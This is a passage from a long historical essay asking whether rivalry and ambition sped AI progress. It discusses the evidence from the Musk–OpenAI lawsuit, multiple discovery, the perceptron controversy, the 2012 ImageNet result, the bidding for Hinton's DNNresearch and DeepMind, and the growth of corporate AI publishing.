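Selecting which documents to publish also weakens the evidence. Suppose a lawyer searches ten independent documents and publishes one that blames the rumour. Each document has the original 40 per cent chance of containing such a sentence if the rumour moved the release, and 10 per cent if it didn't. The lawyer would find at least one 99 per cent of the time if the rumour had moved the release, but also 65 per cent of the time if it hadn't. Starting from even odds, a reader who knows only that the lawyer found one should put the probability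 that the rumour moved the release at 0.60. If the same sentence had come from a single document picked at random, the probability would be 0.8.

### Where the evidence comes from

Lawsuits make public some of the best evidence about AI companies, since people wrote much of it at the time and did not expect outsiders to read it. But the parties choose what to quote. In a suit against OpenAI, Elon Musk's lawyers quoted a private note from 2017 in which Greg Brockman, a co-founder, concluded that "we truly want the b-corp", a for-profit company. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) restored the surrounding lines, including Brockman's remark that it was "not super clear how we get there". OpenAI was selective too, and left a gap in one of its longer extracts. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Are diary entries of Greg Brockman for OpenAI Elon Musk's best evidence* (2026), the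 judge ruled that the notes could be read in different ways, one of which would support Musk's claim of fraud.

Courts also exclude evidence for reasons that wouldn't matter to a historian. The Next Web reports that jurors in the case did not see a hostile exchange that Musk and Brockman had two days before the trial, because the judge ruled messages about a settlement inadmissible. Even a complete diary is limited evidence of a cause, because people write down wishes and worries they never act on.

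Memoirs and biographies may hide rivalry, because scientists are supposed to be modest as well as original. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, offers the rule of thumb that a biography that calls its subject indifferent to priority will often describe a priority dispute a few pages later. One biography of the surgeon William Halsted calls him indifferent to such matters, then about twenty pages later prints a letter in which he complains that a colleague failed to credit his work on cocaine as an anaesthetic. Other accounts focus on the race. In *Behavior Patterns of Scientists*, Merton notes that James Watson's account of discovering the structure of DNA is mainly about beating a rival and openly states his ambition to win the Nobel Prize. Watson's frankness is good evidence of motive, but he wrote knowing who had won, and a race makes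 a better story.

Recruiting and fundraising talk is weaker evidence. Founders have a reason to tell investors that a competitor is six months ahead whether or not they believe it, so they are almost as likely to say it either way. A statement that goes against the speaker's interests is more informative, such as a founder's admission to investors that the company released a product too early.

Journalists can question several people separately and compare their answers with dated messages. But former employees who agree to talk may be angry with the company or own shares in it, and several anonymous quotations can come from one group of friends. Hindsight can also distort memory. Someone who remembers "knowing" that a product would succeed may have forgotten the doubts of the time, so a calendar entry is usually better evidence of a date than an interview five years later.

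### Comparing firms under different pressure

Comparing real cases can give some evidence of what would have happened without a motive, which a single history can't show. Suppose a rival launches a product that threatens one developer's customers but not another's. The threatened developer then cuts its testing time from six months to three, and the other cuts its own from six to five. If both would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the threat accounts for two of the three months the first developer cut. This estimate is too low if the launch also led the second developer to cut its testing, and too high if the first developer cut its testing partly because it got better tools.

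Chance events make such comparisons more convincing. Levy describes a study by Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken of assassination attempts on political leaders. Countries where people try to kill the leader differ from other countries, but whether the attempt succeeds is largely luck. Successful attempts, unlike failed ones, changed the likelihood of war and of institutional change, which is strong evidence that individual leaders matter. A similar test of a founder's ambition would use departures caused by illness or accident, because when a board dismisses a founder, the company is usually already in trouble.

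Quantitative studies extend these comparisons to many firms. Event studies measure whether spending or release dates shift after a rival's announcement. Regressions compare firms while adjusting for differences such as size and revenue, and decompositions divide progress among inputs such as computing and better methods. All of these methods still rely on counterfactuals. As Fearon points out, interpreting a regression causally means assuming that the other causes would not have differed systematically if the firms had faced different amounts of competition. That assumption is doubtful if competition is fiercest in the most promising markets, where firms would spend heavily anyway.

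### Multiple discovery

When two or more people or teams independently reach the same result at about the same time, that is good evidence that no one of them was indispensable. Such multiple discoveries are common. *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (Lemley, 2011) cites a 1922 list of 148 and describes how Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. Backpropagation also had more than one discoverer.

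How many people made a discovery depends on what one accepts as the same discovery. Lemley treats Thomas Edison's light bulb as an improvement on a lamp by Sawyer and Man. IPWatchdog's *A Critique of Mark Lemley's "The Myth of the Sole Inventor"* (2011) objects that Sawyer and Man's lamps lasted only a few hours, while Edison's lasted about a hundred times as long and made electric lighting economically viable. Similarly, two laboratories may have the same idea for a neural network, but only one may make it work well enough to convince anybody.

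Merton argued in a 1961 passage, quoted in the University of Turku's *Classics in Historiography of Science*, that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". Scientists often drop a problem once somebody else has solved it, so someone else would probably have made some of the discoveries that look unique. But the theory's supporters can explain any lone discovery this way, which makes the theory hard to refute. Merton still thought outstanding individuals mattered. In his view, others would eventually make a genius's discoveries, but it might take a considerable number of less gifted scientists to do so.

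Rivalry can matter to a discovery even when no single rival was needed for it. Suppose five laboratories work on a problem, and each independently has a 50 per cent chance of solving it within a year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 97 per cent, and closing any one of them reduces it only to 94 per cent. But suppose each laboratory would have only a 10 per cent chance if it did not fear the others. Without the rivalry, the chance that at least one succeeds within the year falls to 41 per cent. With the rivalry, there is an 81 per cent chance that two or more succeed, so rivalry would cause most of the multiple discoveries that might be taken as evidence that it was unnecessary.

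Merton argued that a discovery may be nearly inevitable while many scientists are working on a problem. Historians, however, usually know only who succeeded, not how many tried. If funders reduce the number of scientists working on a problem to avoid "wasteful duplication", nobody may make the discovery for a long time. Duplicate discoveries can also help an idea spread, since scientists often overlook it the first time somebody publishes it.

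There is some direct evidence that rivals spur each other on. Merton cites a survey in which eminent American scientists named rivalry as a motive for their work more often than anything except curiosity. According to Lemley, Bell rushed to the patent office before the telephone was finished, and Eli Whitney seems to have filed for a patent on the cotton gin after a warning about competitors. Both examples are better evidence that rivalry led people to file earlier than that it led them to invent earlier. When several people invent the same thing independently, Lemley considers it more logical to infer that somebody would have had the idea anyway. But he allows that without competition perhaps none of them would have succeeded, and he calls the evidence on how much racing motivates inventors unclear.

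What the teams knew about each other can help to decide between these readings. If two teams reached the same result without suspecting that anyone else was trying, the ideas and tools they needed were probably already available. If they had followed each other's progress for months, either rivalry or the available ideas and tools could explain why they finished together. To separate the two, a researcher would need evidence of what each team did differently after hearing about the other.

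## Did rivalry and ambition among researchers bring about the breakthrough of 2012?

The network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 came from a line of research that most of the field had abandoned twice, in the late 1960s and again in the 1990s. Personal rivalry contributed to the first retreat. After the second, a few researchers continued with little encouragement, and by 2012 several groups had much of what they needed to get a similar result.

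### The perceptron controversy

In July 1958 Frank Rosenblatt and his sponsor, the US Office of Naval Research, demonstrated the perceptron to the press in Washington. *The New York Times* reported that the Navy expected later machines to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". The simulated perceptron in the demonstration learned only to tell whether a square was on the left or the right, and was correct in 97 of 100 trials. Olazaran (1991) points out in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* that it could not have told squares from triangles scattered in the same way, because it compared figures by how much they overlapped.

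Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved. Marshall Yovits, who managed the Navy's funding, told him that a government office has to publicise its work to keep public support. Rosenblatt complained that the newspapers had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds", and in 1962 he published a list of fifteen problems that perceptrons still had.

Frank Rosenblatt's best-known critic was Marvin Minsky, a former classmate at the Bronx High School of Science. Minsky had worked on neural networks himself before he turned to symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules for manipulating symbols. The two men argued publicly at conferences, and their colleagues enjoyed watching. In 1963 Minsky and the mathematician Seymour Papert began to work out what perceptrons could not do, and they published the results in 1969 as *Perceptrons*.

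A small example shows the kind of limit they had in mind. A perceptron with one layer of adjustable weights outputs yes when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold θ. Suppose it has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output yes only when exactly one of them is 1. Either input alone must produce a yes, so *w*₁ > θ and *w*₂ > θ. When both inputs are 0, the sum is 0 and the output must be no, so θ can't be negative. When both are 1, the output must also be no, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ θ. But two weights that each exceed θ add up to more than 2θ, which is at least θ, so no weights will work. A second layer solves this problem, but nobody in the field had a good way to train one. Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement" that work on networks with more layers would be sterile.

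Minsky and Papert were also competing with perceptron researchers for money. Minsky told Olazaran that those researchers "were trying to get money to build bigger machines", although the existing ones were not making progress. In his 1988 essay *One AI or Many?*, Papert wrote that there had been "some hostility in the energy behind the research", partly because he and Minsky thought that neural networks were wasting funds. Charles Rosen, who ran a competing perceptron project, guessed that Minsky resented an upstart's fame in a field Minsky had given up. Papert's admission is better evidence of motive than Rosen's guess because it reflects badly on Papert himself. In the same essay, Papert describes the standard history as a romantic story with the resonances of a fairy tale.

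In a 1996 paper on the dispute, Olazaran concludes that the proofs left room for several interpretations, and that researchers came to read them as a verdict on all neural networks because symbolic AI had by then become an established field with its own funding and authority. But he starts from a sociological theory in which technical superiority never explains why a controversy ends, so he would probably have reached a similar conclusion about any dispute. His interviews and dates are more useful evidence than his theory.

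The timing suggests that the book was not the main cause, since two of the three leading groups had left the field before it appeared. Bernard Widrow's group had moved to antennas and signal filters, and Rosen's, at the Stanford Research Institute, had turned to robotics after its funding ran out in 1966. Marvin Denicoff, another Navy official, told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger grants well before 1969. The Navy could offer about $40,000 or $50,000, while the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, gave symbolic AI hundreds of thousands or millions. But Minsky had been making many of his arguments in public since the late 1950s, so he may have influenced these decisions without the book. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

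More money might not have helped much. Yovits thought a large machine would have been pointless because "the means of implementation were not there". The 2012 network took five or six days to train. As a rough estimate, if computers doubled in power every two years, in line with Moore's law, the same training on similarly priced equipment would have taken about 45,000 years in 1969 and 120 years in 1986.

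Lack of computing power therefore delayed a result like that of 2012 far more than personal rivalry did. The quarrel may have delayed the ideas more than the result. Seppo Linnainmaa and Paul Werbos both worked out versions of backpropagation in the 1970s, when few people were looking for a way to train networks with several layers. A more active field might have adopted it around 1976 instead of 1986 and built useful small networks, such as cheque readers, somewhat sooner.

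### Why a few people carried on

Backpropagation made neural networks popular again in the late 1980s, but the revival didn't last. In an interview quoted in Deep Dojo's *A Firsthand History of Deep Learning*, Geoffrey Hinton explains that by the 1990s other methods were easier for novices and did as well or better on many problems. Competition for credit draws scientists to problems their colleagues consider important, so it would have led an ambitious young researcher away from neural networks.

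Hinton had started out despite similar advice. On the podcast *Machine Learning*, he recalls that almost everybody at Edinburgh thought neural networks were nonsense and told him to do symbolic AI. He now says that he, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio "all knew" that neural networks would eventually win. Hindsight may have coloured that memory, but he expressed similar confidence in 1992. Sandusky (2024), in *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*, quotes an article from that year in which he predicted that artificial networks would "sooner or later" converge on the learning methods that evolution had found. Facts about the brain would then make sense, he wrote, and many new applications would become feasible. He wanted to understand the brain as well as build useful machines, and he expected this to take time.

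Hinton also cared what colleagues thought. When he, LeCun and Bengio won the 2018 Turing Award, he called it "sort of an acceptance by the computer science community that this stuff isn't crazy", according to the University of Toronto's *A.M. Turing Award, the 'Nobel Prize of computing,' given to Hinton*. A wish for recognition can keep someone in an unpopular field, since the few who stay will get most of the credit if it succeeds. But most people who take that chance fail, and historians rarely write about them.

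The minority also needed salaries. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which is funded by governments and private donors, gave Hinton a fellowship in 1987. He told CIFAR that the fellowship was part of the reason he moved to Canada, and that it let him pursue his research alongside his teaching. Canada's science and engineering research council also supported him. In 2004 Hinton, Bengio and others persuaded CIFAR to start a programme, Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception, to study how the brain learns to see and to build machines that learn in similar ways. Hinton led it for ten years. LeCun joined, as did Andrew Ng, who later worked on neural networks at Google. The programme held its first summer school in 2005, for 28 students.

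CIFAR has an obvious interest in telling this story, and its fellows might have found money elsewhere. But the programme brought together people who had few colleagues at home, when, according to Hinton, their approach was unpopular.

LeCun joined Bell Labs in 1988, and by one account his system eventually read more than 10 per cent of the cheques deposited in the United States. It used convolutional networks, which detect the same small patterns anywhere in an image, so a company had a working product based on them more than a decade before the boom. Its success didn't lead other firms to pursue larger networks. Jürgen Schmidhuber's group worked separately at IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory, so the idea didn't depend entirely on researchers in Canada.

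### A dataset built for other methods

Fei-Fei Li was hardly thinking about neural networks when she started ImageNet in 2007. Her earlier collection of 9,000 pictures in 101 categories had improved her own programs and given other researchers a common test. She had also come across an estimate that people recognise about 30,000 kinds of object, and she wanted a dataset on that scale. She used WordNet, a database of English words, to list 22,000 things that a photograph could show.

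According to Understanding AI's history, which draws on Li's memoir, a mentor told her a few months later that she had "taken this idea way too far". The mentor said the trick was to grow with her field, not to leap so far ahead of it. Many colleagues doubted that the algorithms of the time could benefit from so many pictures. The project strained her budget for two years, and when she presented it in 2009, the conference gave her a poster slot instead of a talk.

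Li then turned ImageNet into an annual contest to attract attention. Eleven teams entered in 2010. Fewer entered in 2011, and the winner barely improved on the 2010 result. Both winners used support vector machines, a simpler method that draws boundaries between categories using image features that researchers chose in advance. Li began to wonder whether she had lost her bet.

In 2009 Hinton's group used Nvidia's CUDA platform to train a speech recognition network on graphics processors, and the results surprised him. He told a conference of about a thousand researchers to buy Nvidia's cards, then asked the company for a free one, but it refused.

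### The Toronto entry

Ilya Sutskever, one of Hinton's students, had the idea of entering the contest. He was convinced that a large convolutional network "must succeed if we just can have the compute", as he said in a 2023 conversation quoted in JikGuard's *AlexNet, the AI model that started it all, released in source code*. According to the Computer History Museum's *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, Sutskever persuaded a fellow student, Alex Krizhevsky, to build it. Krizhevsky was unusually good at making code run fast on graphics processors and had already written a program that trained convolutional networks on small images. He extended it to run on two cards at once and spent about a year adjusting and retraining the network on a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house.

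*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017), a reprint of the 2012 paper with a new introduction and epilogue, describes how the network worked. It had eight layers of adjustable weights and went through 1.2 million labelled pictures about ninety times. Each neuron added up its weighted inputs and passed on the total if it was positive and zero otherwise. In a test on smaller pictures, a network using this rule learned six times faster than one using an older rule. To stop the network from memorising its examples, Krizhevsky trained it on shifted and mirrored copies of the pictures and switched off a random half of the neurons in two layers at each step (dropout).

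The contest allowed five guesses for each picture and counted an error if none was right. ImageNet's official results include these entries:

| Team | Method | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Toronto | Seven networks, two of them also trained on additional ImageNet pictures | 15.3% |
| Toronto | Five networks, contest pictures only | 16.4% |
| ISI (University of Tokyo) | Hand-designed image features | 26.2% |
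| Oxford | Hand-designed image features | 27.0% |
| Xerox and INRIA | Hand-designed image features | 27.1% |

Extra data and averaging several networks account for little of Toronto's lead. One network trained only on the contest pictures still had an error rate of 18.2 per cent, eight points lower than the runner-up's. The three teams behind Toronto finished within a point of one another, and all used closely related methods. They were competing hard to make small improvements to an approach that was about to become obsolete.

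In October Krizhevsky presented the result in Florence, where LeCun called it a turning point in the history of computer vision. Around the same time, a leading vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators because it used neural networks and therefore, the reviewers thought, gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Within a year or two, according to Krizhevsky and colleagues, the field had switched to deep networks. According to the University of Toronto, Hinton later joked that Sutskever had the idea, Krizhevsky did the work, and Hinton got the Nobel Prize.

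### Who else was close?

Dan Cireşan, Schmidhuber and others at IDSIA had trained deep convolutional networks on graphics processors by early 2011. That summer their network won a contest to recognise German traffic signs, making fewer mistakes than people did on average. In their paper, the Toronto researchers cited this group's work and called their own design "somewhat similar". But the traffic-sign contest had 43 categories and about 50,000 pictures, while ImageNet's had a thousand categories and more than a million pictures. Vision researchers could dismiss success on a small, tidy problem. The Computer History Museum also says that earlier results failed to move the field because the datasets were small.

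Speech recognition researchers had turned to deep networks before the ImageNet result. In 2011 Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu at Microsoft reported that a deep network had cut the share of words a system got wrong in recorded telephone conversations from 27.4 to 18.5 per cent. The next year Hinton and researchers at Microsoft, Google and IBM published a joint paper reporting similar gains at all four groups. This is strong evidence that the method was ready, but the groups were not independent, because Hinton's students had taken the technique to the companies during internships. The joint paper suggests that, at this stage, firms that competed in speech products were willing to share their methods.

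Google was also working on ImageNet, using a different method. By the middle of 2012 Quoc Le, Andrew Ng and colleagues at Google and Stanford had trained a very large network on 16,000 processor cores, mostly with unlabelled pictures from YouTube. It then chose the right category from ImageNet's 22,000 about 16 per cent of the time, a 70 per cent improvement on the previous best. They used ordinary processors and a less effective method, but they had the money and staff to try other approaches.

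If Krizhevsky had said no to Sutskever, the next obvious chance for a similar upset would have been the autumn of 2013, because the contest took place once a year. LeCun's group at New York University entered convolutional networks that year, but by then everyone had seen Toronto's result and could copy its methods. If IDSIA, New York and Google would each have succeeded at a rate of 0.25 a year, the simple race model gives an expected wait of 16 months and a 10 per cent chance of waiting more than three years. At a rate of 0.15, these rise to 27 months and 26 per cent.

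These rates are guesses, but the evidence limits how far off they can be. The cards were on sale, the dataset was free to download, training took less than a week, and Google and Microsoft were already hiring people who understood neural networks. But only one of the six teams that entered the main task in 2012 used a deep network, so few people were trying. A delay of one to two years seems the best estimate. The delay would have been longer if Hinton had left the field in 1987, since he trained Krizhevsky and Sutskever, employed LeCun for a year after his doctorate and helped to bring deep networks into speech recognition. Hinton has said of his life's work that "if I hadn't done it, somebody else would have", but he called this "the normal excuse", and Crosley, who quotes the remark, notes that it was about regret.

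There is little sign that a race brought the result forward. The contest gave Krizhevsky a deadline and a score to beat, which may have kept him adjusting the network for a year. But no other entrant was close, and although the Toronto team knew of IDSIA's work and cited it, that is poor evidence that they hurried because of it. Ambition fits the facts better than rivalry. Li and Hinton both took risks that the ordinary competition for publications and grants discouraged, and Sutskever chose the hardest public test available because he expected to do well on it.

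### Who deserves the credit?

The people who built these networks have since argued at length about who invented what. Several of the main ideas appeared more than once:

| Idea | Earlier work | Later work that became well known |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Linnainmaa (1970s); Werbos (1974) | LeCun (1985); Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) |
| Convolutional design | Kunihiko Fukushima (1979) | LeCun and colleagues, trained with backpropagation (1989–90) |
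| Neurons that output zero or their positive total | Fukushima (1969) | Nair and Hinton (2010) |
| "Hopfield" network, a type of memory | Shun-ichi Amari (1972) | John Hopfield (1982) |
| Deep convolutional networks on graphics processors | Cireşan and colleagues (2011) | Krizhevsky and colleagues (2012) |

Schmidhuber has campaigned hardest for earlier researchers to get credit. One aim of his long survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) was to assign credit, though he admitted that familiarity with his own group's work had surely biased it. After LeCun, Bengio and Hinton published a review of deep learning in *Nature* in 2015, Schmidhuber responded with *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, whose title uses the three men's joking name for themselves. He complained that they cited one another heavily and left out Alexey Ivakhnenko, who had published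 learning methods for deep networks in the 1960s. The CIFAR programme that helped neural networks survive may also have made its members more likely to cite each other.

The quarrel over credit has extended to prizes. When Hinton received the Honda Prize, Schmidhuber listed six "false and/or misleading attributions" in the announcement, beginning with the invention of backpropagation. Synced (2020) reported Hinton's reply that he had not invented it. The reprinted ImageNet paper cites both Linnainmaa and Werbos. In *Scientific Integrity and the History of Deep Learning*, Schmidhuber made similar objections to the 2018 Turing Award, pointing to work by Amari, Fukushima and Rosenblatt. He later objected to the Nobel Prize that Hopfield and Hinton shared in 2024.

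LeCun answers in Analytics India Magazine that Schmidhuber wants anyone with "the germ of an idea" to get credit for everything that follows. Schmidhuber replies that science settles such disputes by the dates on publications and patents, no matter how many people take the other side.

Dates are the right test of who came first, and they make it hard to believe that any one person was indispensable to the ideas, but they are a poor guide to what delayed the breakthrough. Fukushima's design was 33 years old when Krizhevsky won the contest, so a second inventor of it in 1980 would have made little difference. By 2011 the shortage was of people willing to spend a year making a large network work on a problem that sceptics respected, and LeCun's emphasis on later development is more useful for explaining the delay.

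The disputes are also good evidence that recognition matters a great deal to these scientists. But most of the surviving arguments date from after 2012, when there were prizes to share. A scientist who fought for credit in 2015 probably wanted it in 2009 too, but that doesn't show that wanting credit made anyone work faster. Schmidhuber's group had the same incentive in 2012 and didn't enter Li's contest.

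## What did the companies' bidding for researchers after 2012 change?

A few days after the Toronto team's ImageNet paper appeared, the Chinese search company Baidu offered Geoffrey Hinton and his two students $12 million to work there for a few years. By the end of January 2014, Google had bought DeepMind and the new company Hinton had formed with his students, and Facebook had hired Yann LeCun. Moving these researchers between employers may not have made deep learning advance any sooner.

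### The auction of DNNresearch

Hinton asked Baidu whether he could seek other offers first, and Baidu agreed. According to Metz (2021), in *The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy*, an article adapted from the book *Genius Makers*, Hinton and his students realised that technology firms would pay far more to acquire a company than to hire three academics. They therefore founded DNNresearch, which had three members, no product and no plan to make one. Hinton discussed the sale at a conference in 2025, in *Geoffrey Hinton and Jeff Dean in Conversation*, and compared acquisition money with salary money by saying that "one's 10 times bigger than the other", according to TeamDay's *Hinton & Jeff Dean*.

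Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind, then a two-year-old London start-up, bid by email in December 2012 while Hinton was at a conference near Lake Tahoe. Hinton did not tell them whom they were bidding against. After each bid, the others had an hour to raise the price by at least $1 million. DeepMind, which bid with its own shares, soon dropped out, and Microsoft left for good at about $22 million. Baidu and Google kept bidding until the price reached $44 million. Hinton then suspended the bidding for the night and announced the next day that the auction was over. Google's representatives thought he was joking, because the price was still rising.

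Metz reports that Hinton later admitted he had wanted to sell to Google all along. If so, competition affected the price much more than which company won. Without Baidu, Google would have had to outbid only Microsoft, which gave up at $22 million, and might have paid about half as much. The extra money went to three researchers and did not fund any additional research.

Hinton's admission came years after the sale, but his behaviour at the time supports it, since he turned down money still on offer. A back injury that kept him off commercial flights also made a job in Beijing impractical, and Kai Yu, the Baidu researcher who had first contacted him, had guessed that he would choose an American company. But Metz also describes Hinton and his students debating during the auction which company they would rather join, so they may not have decided beforehand.

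Hinton was motivated partly by the need to provide for his son, who has learning difficulties. In a 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he said he needed several million dollars to be sure of doing so. He had hoped to earn it by teaching an online course, but the course made no money. An equal share of Baidu's first offer would have been $4 million, so he would probably have joined a company at about that time even if only one had wanted him.

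The auction may have mattered more to the companies that lost. Yu believed that the bidding had taught Baidu's leaders how important deep learning would be. On the flight to Beijing he sat next to Li Deng, who had represented Microsoft in the auction, and they talked for hours without revealing what they knew. Metz, a journalist, compares the auction to a starting gun and writes that both men understood their employers would have to respond, but he is reconstructing thoughts that neither man spoke aloud. Still, even executives who couldn't judge a neural network could see that a company was willing to pay more than $40 million for three people who had built one.

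Google already knew about deep learning before the auction. By 2012 it had put a speech recognition method developed by two of Hinton's other students into Android phones, as Hinton told the University of Edinburgh in 2024. Hinton had also offered better speech recognition to Research in Motion, the maker of the BlackBerry, for free, with an intern to install it. According to TeamDay, the company replied that it wasn't interested in speech recognition. A firm whose managers saw a use for the method could therefore get it by taking on an intern.

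Krizhevsky and Sutskever moved to Google, but Hinton divided his time between the company and Toronto. The University of Toronto's *Google acquires U of T neural networks company* reports that the deal would support his graduate students and that Google had recently given his group $600,000. Google was therefore funding some of his research before it employed him.

### Why DeepMind sold

DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis wanted to build artificial general intelligence, a system that could think as flexibly and broadly as a person. The company had published work on programs that learned to play Atari games, but it had no product or revenue. Hassabis looked for a buyer after venture funding dried up, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Demis Hassabis Ignored Elon Musk and Sold DeepMind to Google* (2026).

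Google confirmed in January 2014 that it had bought DeepMind but did not give a price. The news agency report *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014) mentions estimates of $400 million to $500 million. Efrati's *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (2014) puts the price above $500 million, and later accounts give $600 million or $650 million.

Demis Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google although Facebook had offered more. The Mainstream's *Why Demis Hassabis chose Google over Facebook despite a higher offer* describes a dinner at which he tested Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, by changing the subject from AI to virtual reality, augmented reality and 3D printing. Zuckerberg was equally enthusiastic about all of them. Hassabis says he wanted a buyer who "really understood why AI would be bigger than all these other things".

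This story flatters Hassabis, and most versions of it probably go back to him. He also still made $136 million from the lower offer, according to The Spectator's *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*. But Efrati's report from the week of the sale confirms that Facebook was a rival bidder, and turning down a higher price is better evidence of what a founder wants than an interview is. A *Book review* of Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis gives a more practical reason, that Google credibly promised enough computing power.

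DeepMind could not have paid for that computing on its own. Its early investors put in £2 million, according to *DeepMind and Google*, a magazine history of the company. Training AlphaGo Zero, a later Go program that learned entirely by playing against itself, cost an estimated $35 million.

Having several interested buyers also helped the founders set conditions. They spent much of 2013 negotiating to remain a separate unit, they kept their headquarters in London, and Google agreed to set up an ethics board. With only one buyer, they might have had to work on advertising or search. Competition between Google and Facebook may therefore have changed the direction of DeepMind's research by letting Hassabis continue with games and general intelligence, even if it didn't change when the company found a buyer. The sale also disturbed Elon Musk, who had tried to buy DeepMind himself.

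### The other corporate laboratories

Facebook hired LeCun in December 2013 to build an AI laboratory, and he kept his post at New York University. In May 2014 Baidu hired Andrew Ng, who had helped start Google's work on large neural networks, to lead its research. Yoshua Bengio remained a professor in Montreal, contrary to the claim by Tag1, a software company, that within eighteen months the three pioneers of deep learning were at three of the world's biggest companies.

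The firms may have made these appointments in response to one another. Baidu, which had lost the auction, and Facebook, which had not bid, both hired well-known researchers to lead laboratories within eighteen months of it. But both could equally have been responding to the same ImageNet paper. Each had millions of photographs or voice recordings to sort, so a method that cut errors by about two-fifths would have been worth buying even without competitors. A historian would need the firms' internal discussions from 2013 to choose between these explanations, and few of those are public.

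### How many papers came from companies?

In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) measured how far companies moved into AI research after 2012. They collected 171,394 papers published at 57 leading computer science conferences from 2000 to 2019. Ten of the conferences were about AI, and the other 47 covered subjects that deep learning had affected much less, such as software engineering and mobile computing.

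Their method, generalised synthetic control, uses the 47 conferences to estimate what would have happened at the ten without the ImageNet result. It predicts the number of papers from a group of institutions at conference *i* in year *t* as

α*ᵢ* + η*ₜ* + β·*xᵢₜ* + λ*ᵢ*·*fₜ*

α*ᵢ* is a constant for each conference, η*ₜ* is a change common to all conferences in that year, and *xᵢₜ* is the total number of papers at the conference. The last term covers trends, *fₜ*, that nobody has measured directly and that affect some conferences more than others. Ahmed and Wahed estimate those trends from the 47 comparison conferences, then use data from before 2012 to work out how strongly each AI conference followed them. If technology firms wrote 100 papers at an AI conference in a later year and the formula predicts 60, the estimated effect is 40 papers.

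The main count gives a group full credit for a paper if at least one author belongs to the group. A second count splits the credit for each paper among its authors and their employers.

| Group | Change in papers per AI conference per year, whole papers | Change, divided papers |
|---|---|---|
| 46 large technology firms | +44.5 | +22.1 |
| All firms | +46.6 | +26.0 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40.2 | +18.3 |
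| Universities ranked 51–100 | +4.2 (not significant) | −6.1 |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | −0.1 (not significant) | −6.2 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14.3 | −11.9 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5.6 | −7.1 |

Over eight years, the 46 technology firms had authors on about 350 more papers per conference than the formula predicts. The excess was small until 2014 and reached about 180 papers per conference in 2019. Large firms outside technology showed no increase, so money alone does not explain it.

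The estimate assumes that nothing else pushed companies toward AI conferences at the same time and that the comparison conferences were unaffected. Ahmed and Wahed found no effect when they treated software engineering as if deep learning had transformed it in 2012, or when they moved the date of the shock to 2009. These checks make a general rise in corporate publishing an unlikely explanation. They can't rule out that firms moved researchers from other fields into AI, which would reduce corporate publishing at the comparison conferences and exaggerate the effect.

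A bigger difficulty is that the study measures the effect of the ImageNet result, not of the bidding. The 350 papers include everything that followed from the discovery that deep networks worked, even research that a company with no competitors would have funded. So 350 is an upper limit on the number of papers that rivalry could have added to corporate publishing in these years, and the true figure could be far lower.

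### More research, or the same people elsewhere?

The study also can't show whether the total amount of research grew, because its formula adjusts for the size of each conference. The second count gives each paper one unit of credit, however many people wrote it, so for a given number of papers, more credit for companies means less for others. The table therefore mostly shows who did the research.

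The first count can rise sharply just because researchers change employers. If a professor who writes four papers a year takes a half-time job at Google and keeps writing four, Google gains four papers and the university loses none, although nobody has done any more work. Such joint appointments were common, and LeCun had one. Of the increase for all firms, about 41 papers per conference each year had university co-authors and only 8 came from companies alone.

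Ahmed and Wahed cite a 2019 study by Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin, which found that large firms recruited 180 faculty members from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. If all of them still worked for companies in 2019 and each published four papers at these conferences that year, they would account for 720 papers. The total effect that year was about 1,700 papers, so professors who had moved could explain a large part of it, even without counting their former students.

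A researcher who moves to a company may get more done. Someone who wrote four papers a year at a university might write six with a company's engineers and chips, which would give the field two more papers a year, though the company gains all six. But a professor who leaves trains fewer students, and the field might never have had AlexNet if Hinton had taken a full-time company job in 2000.

Machine translation offers a fair comparison between corporate and university research, because Google and Bengio's university group in Montreal worked on it at the same time. Researchers evidently didn't need a corporate job to produce new ideas in the field in 2014. That year, Sutskever and two colleagues at Google built a network that translated sentences from one language to another, but Bengio's group had published a similar design a few months earlier. That autumn the group added attention, which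 lets the network look back at the most relevant words. Google's researchers later made attention the basis of the transformer.

Very large experiments did require a company, or something like it. Hinton said in 2025 that he hadn't fully learned until 2014 that bigger networks work better. At Google, he and Sutskever could act on that lesson with far more computing power than the two graphics cards they had used in Toronto. AlphaGo Zero cost an estimated $35 million, more than a third of the $90 million annual budget of Carnegie Mellon University's robotics laboratory, which Ahmed and Wahed describe as the largest in the world. They also note that the companies' share of papers rose fastest after 2016, when training on large numbers of specialised chips became practical. Hiring was growing in the same years, so we can't tell from the timing whether hiring or computing power caused the rise,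 but the cost of projects like AlphaGo makes computing power the better explanation for them.

DeepMind needed only one rich buyer to provide the computing it needed. If Facebook had not bid, Google would probably still have bought DeepMind, more cheaply and on terms less favourable to the founders. Facebook would probably have bought it if Google had not bid. Without either company, Hassabis would have been raising money from investors who had lost interest, and AlphaGo's victory over the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 might have come years later. Another team might also have done it first, since Facebook had its own Go program by then.

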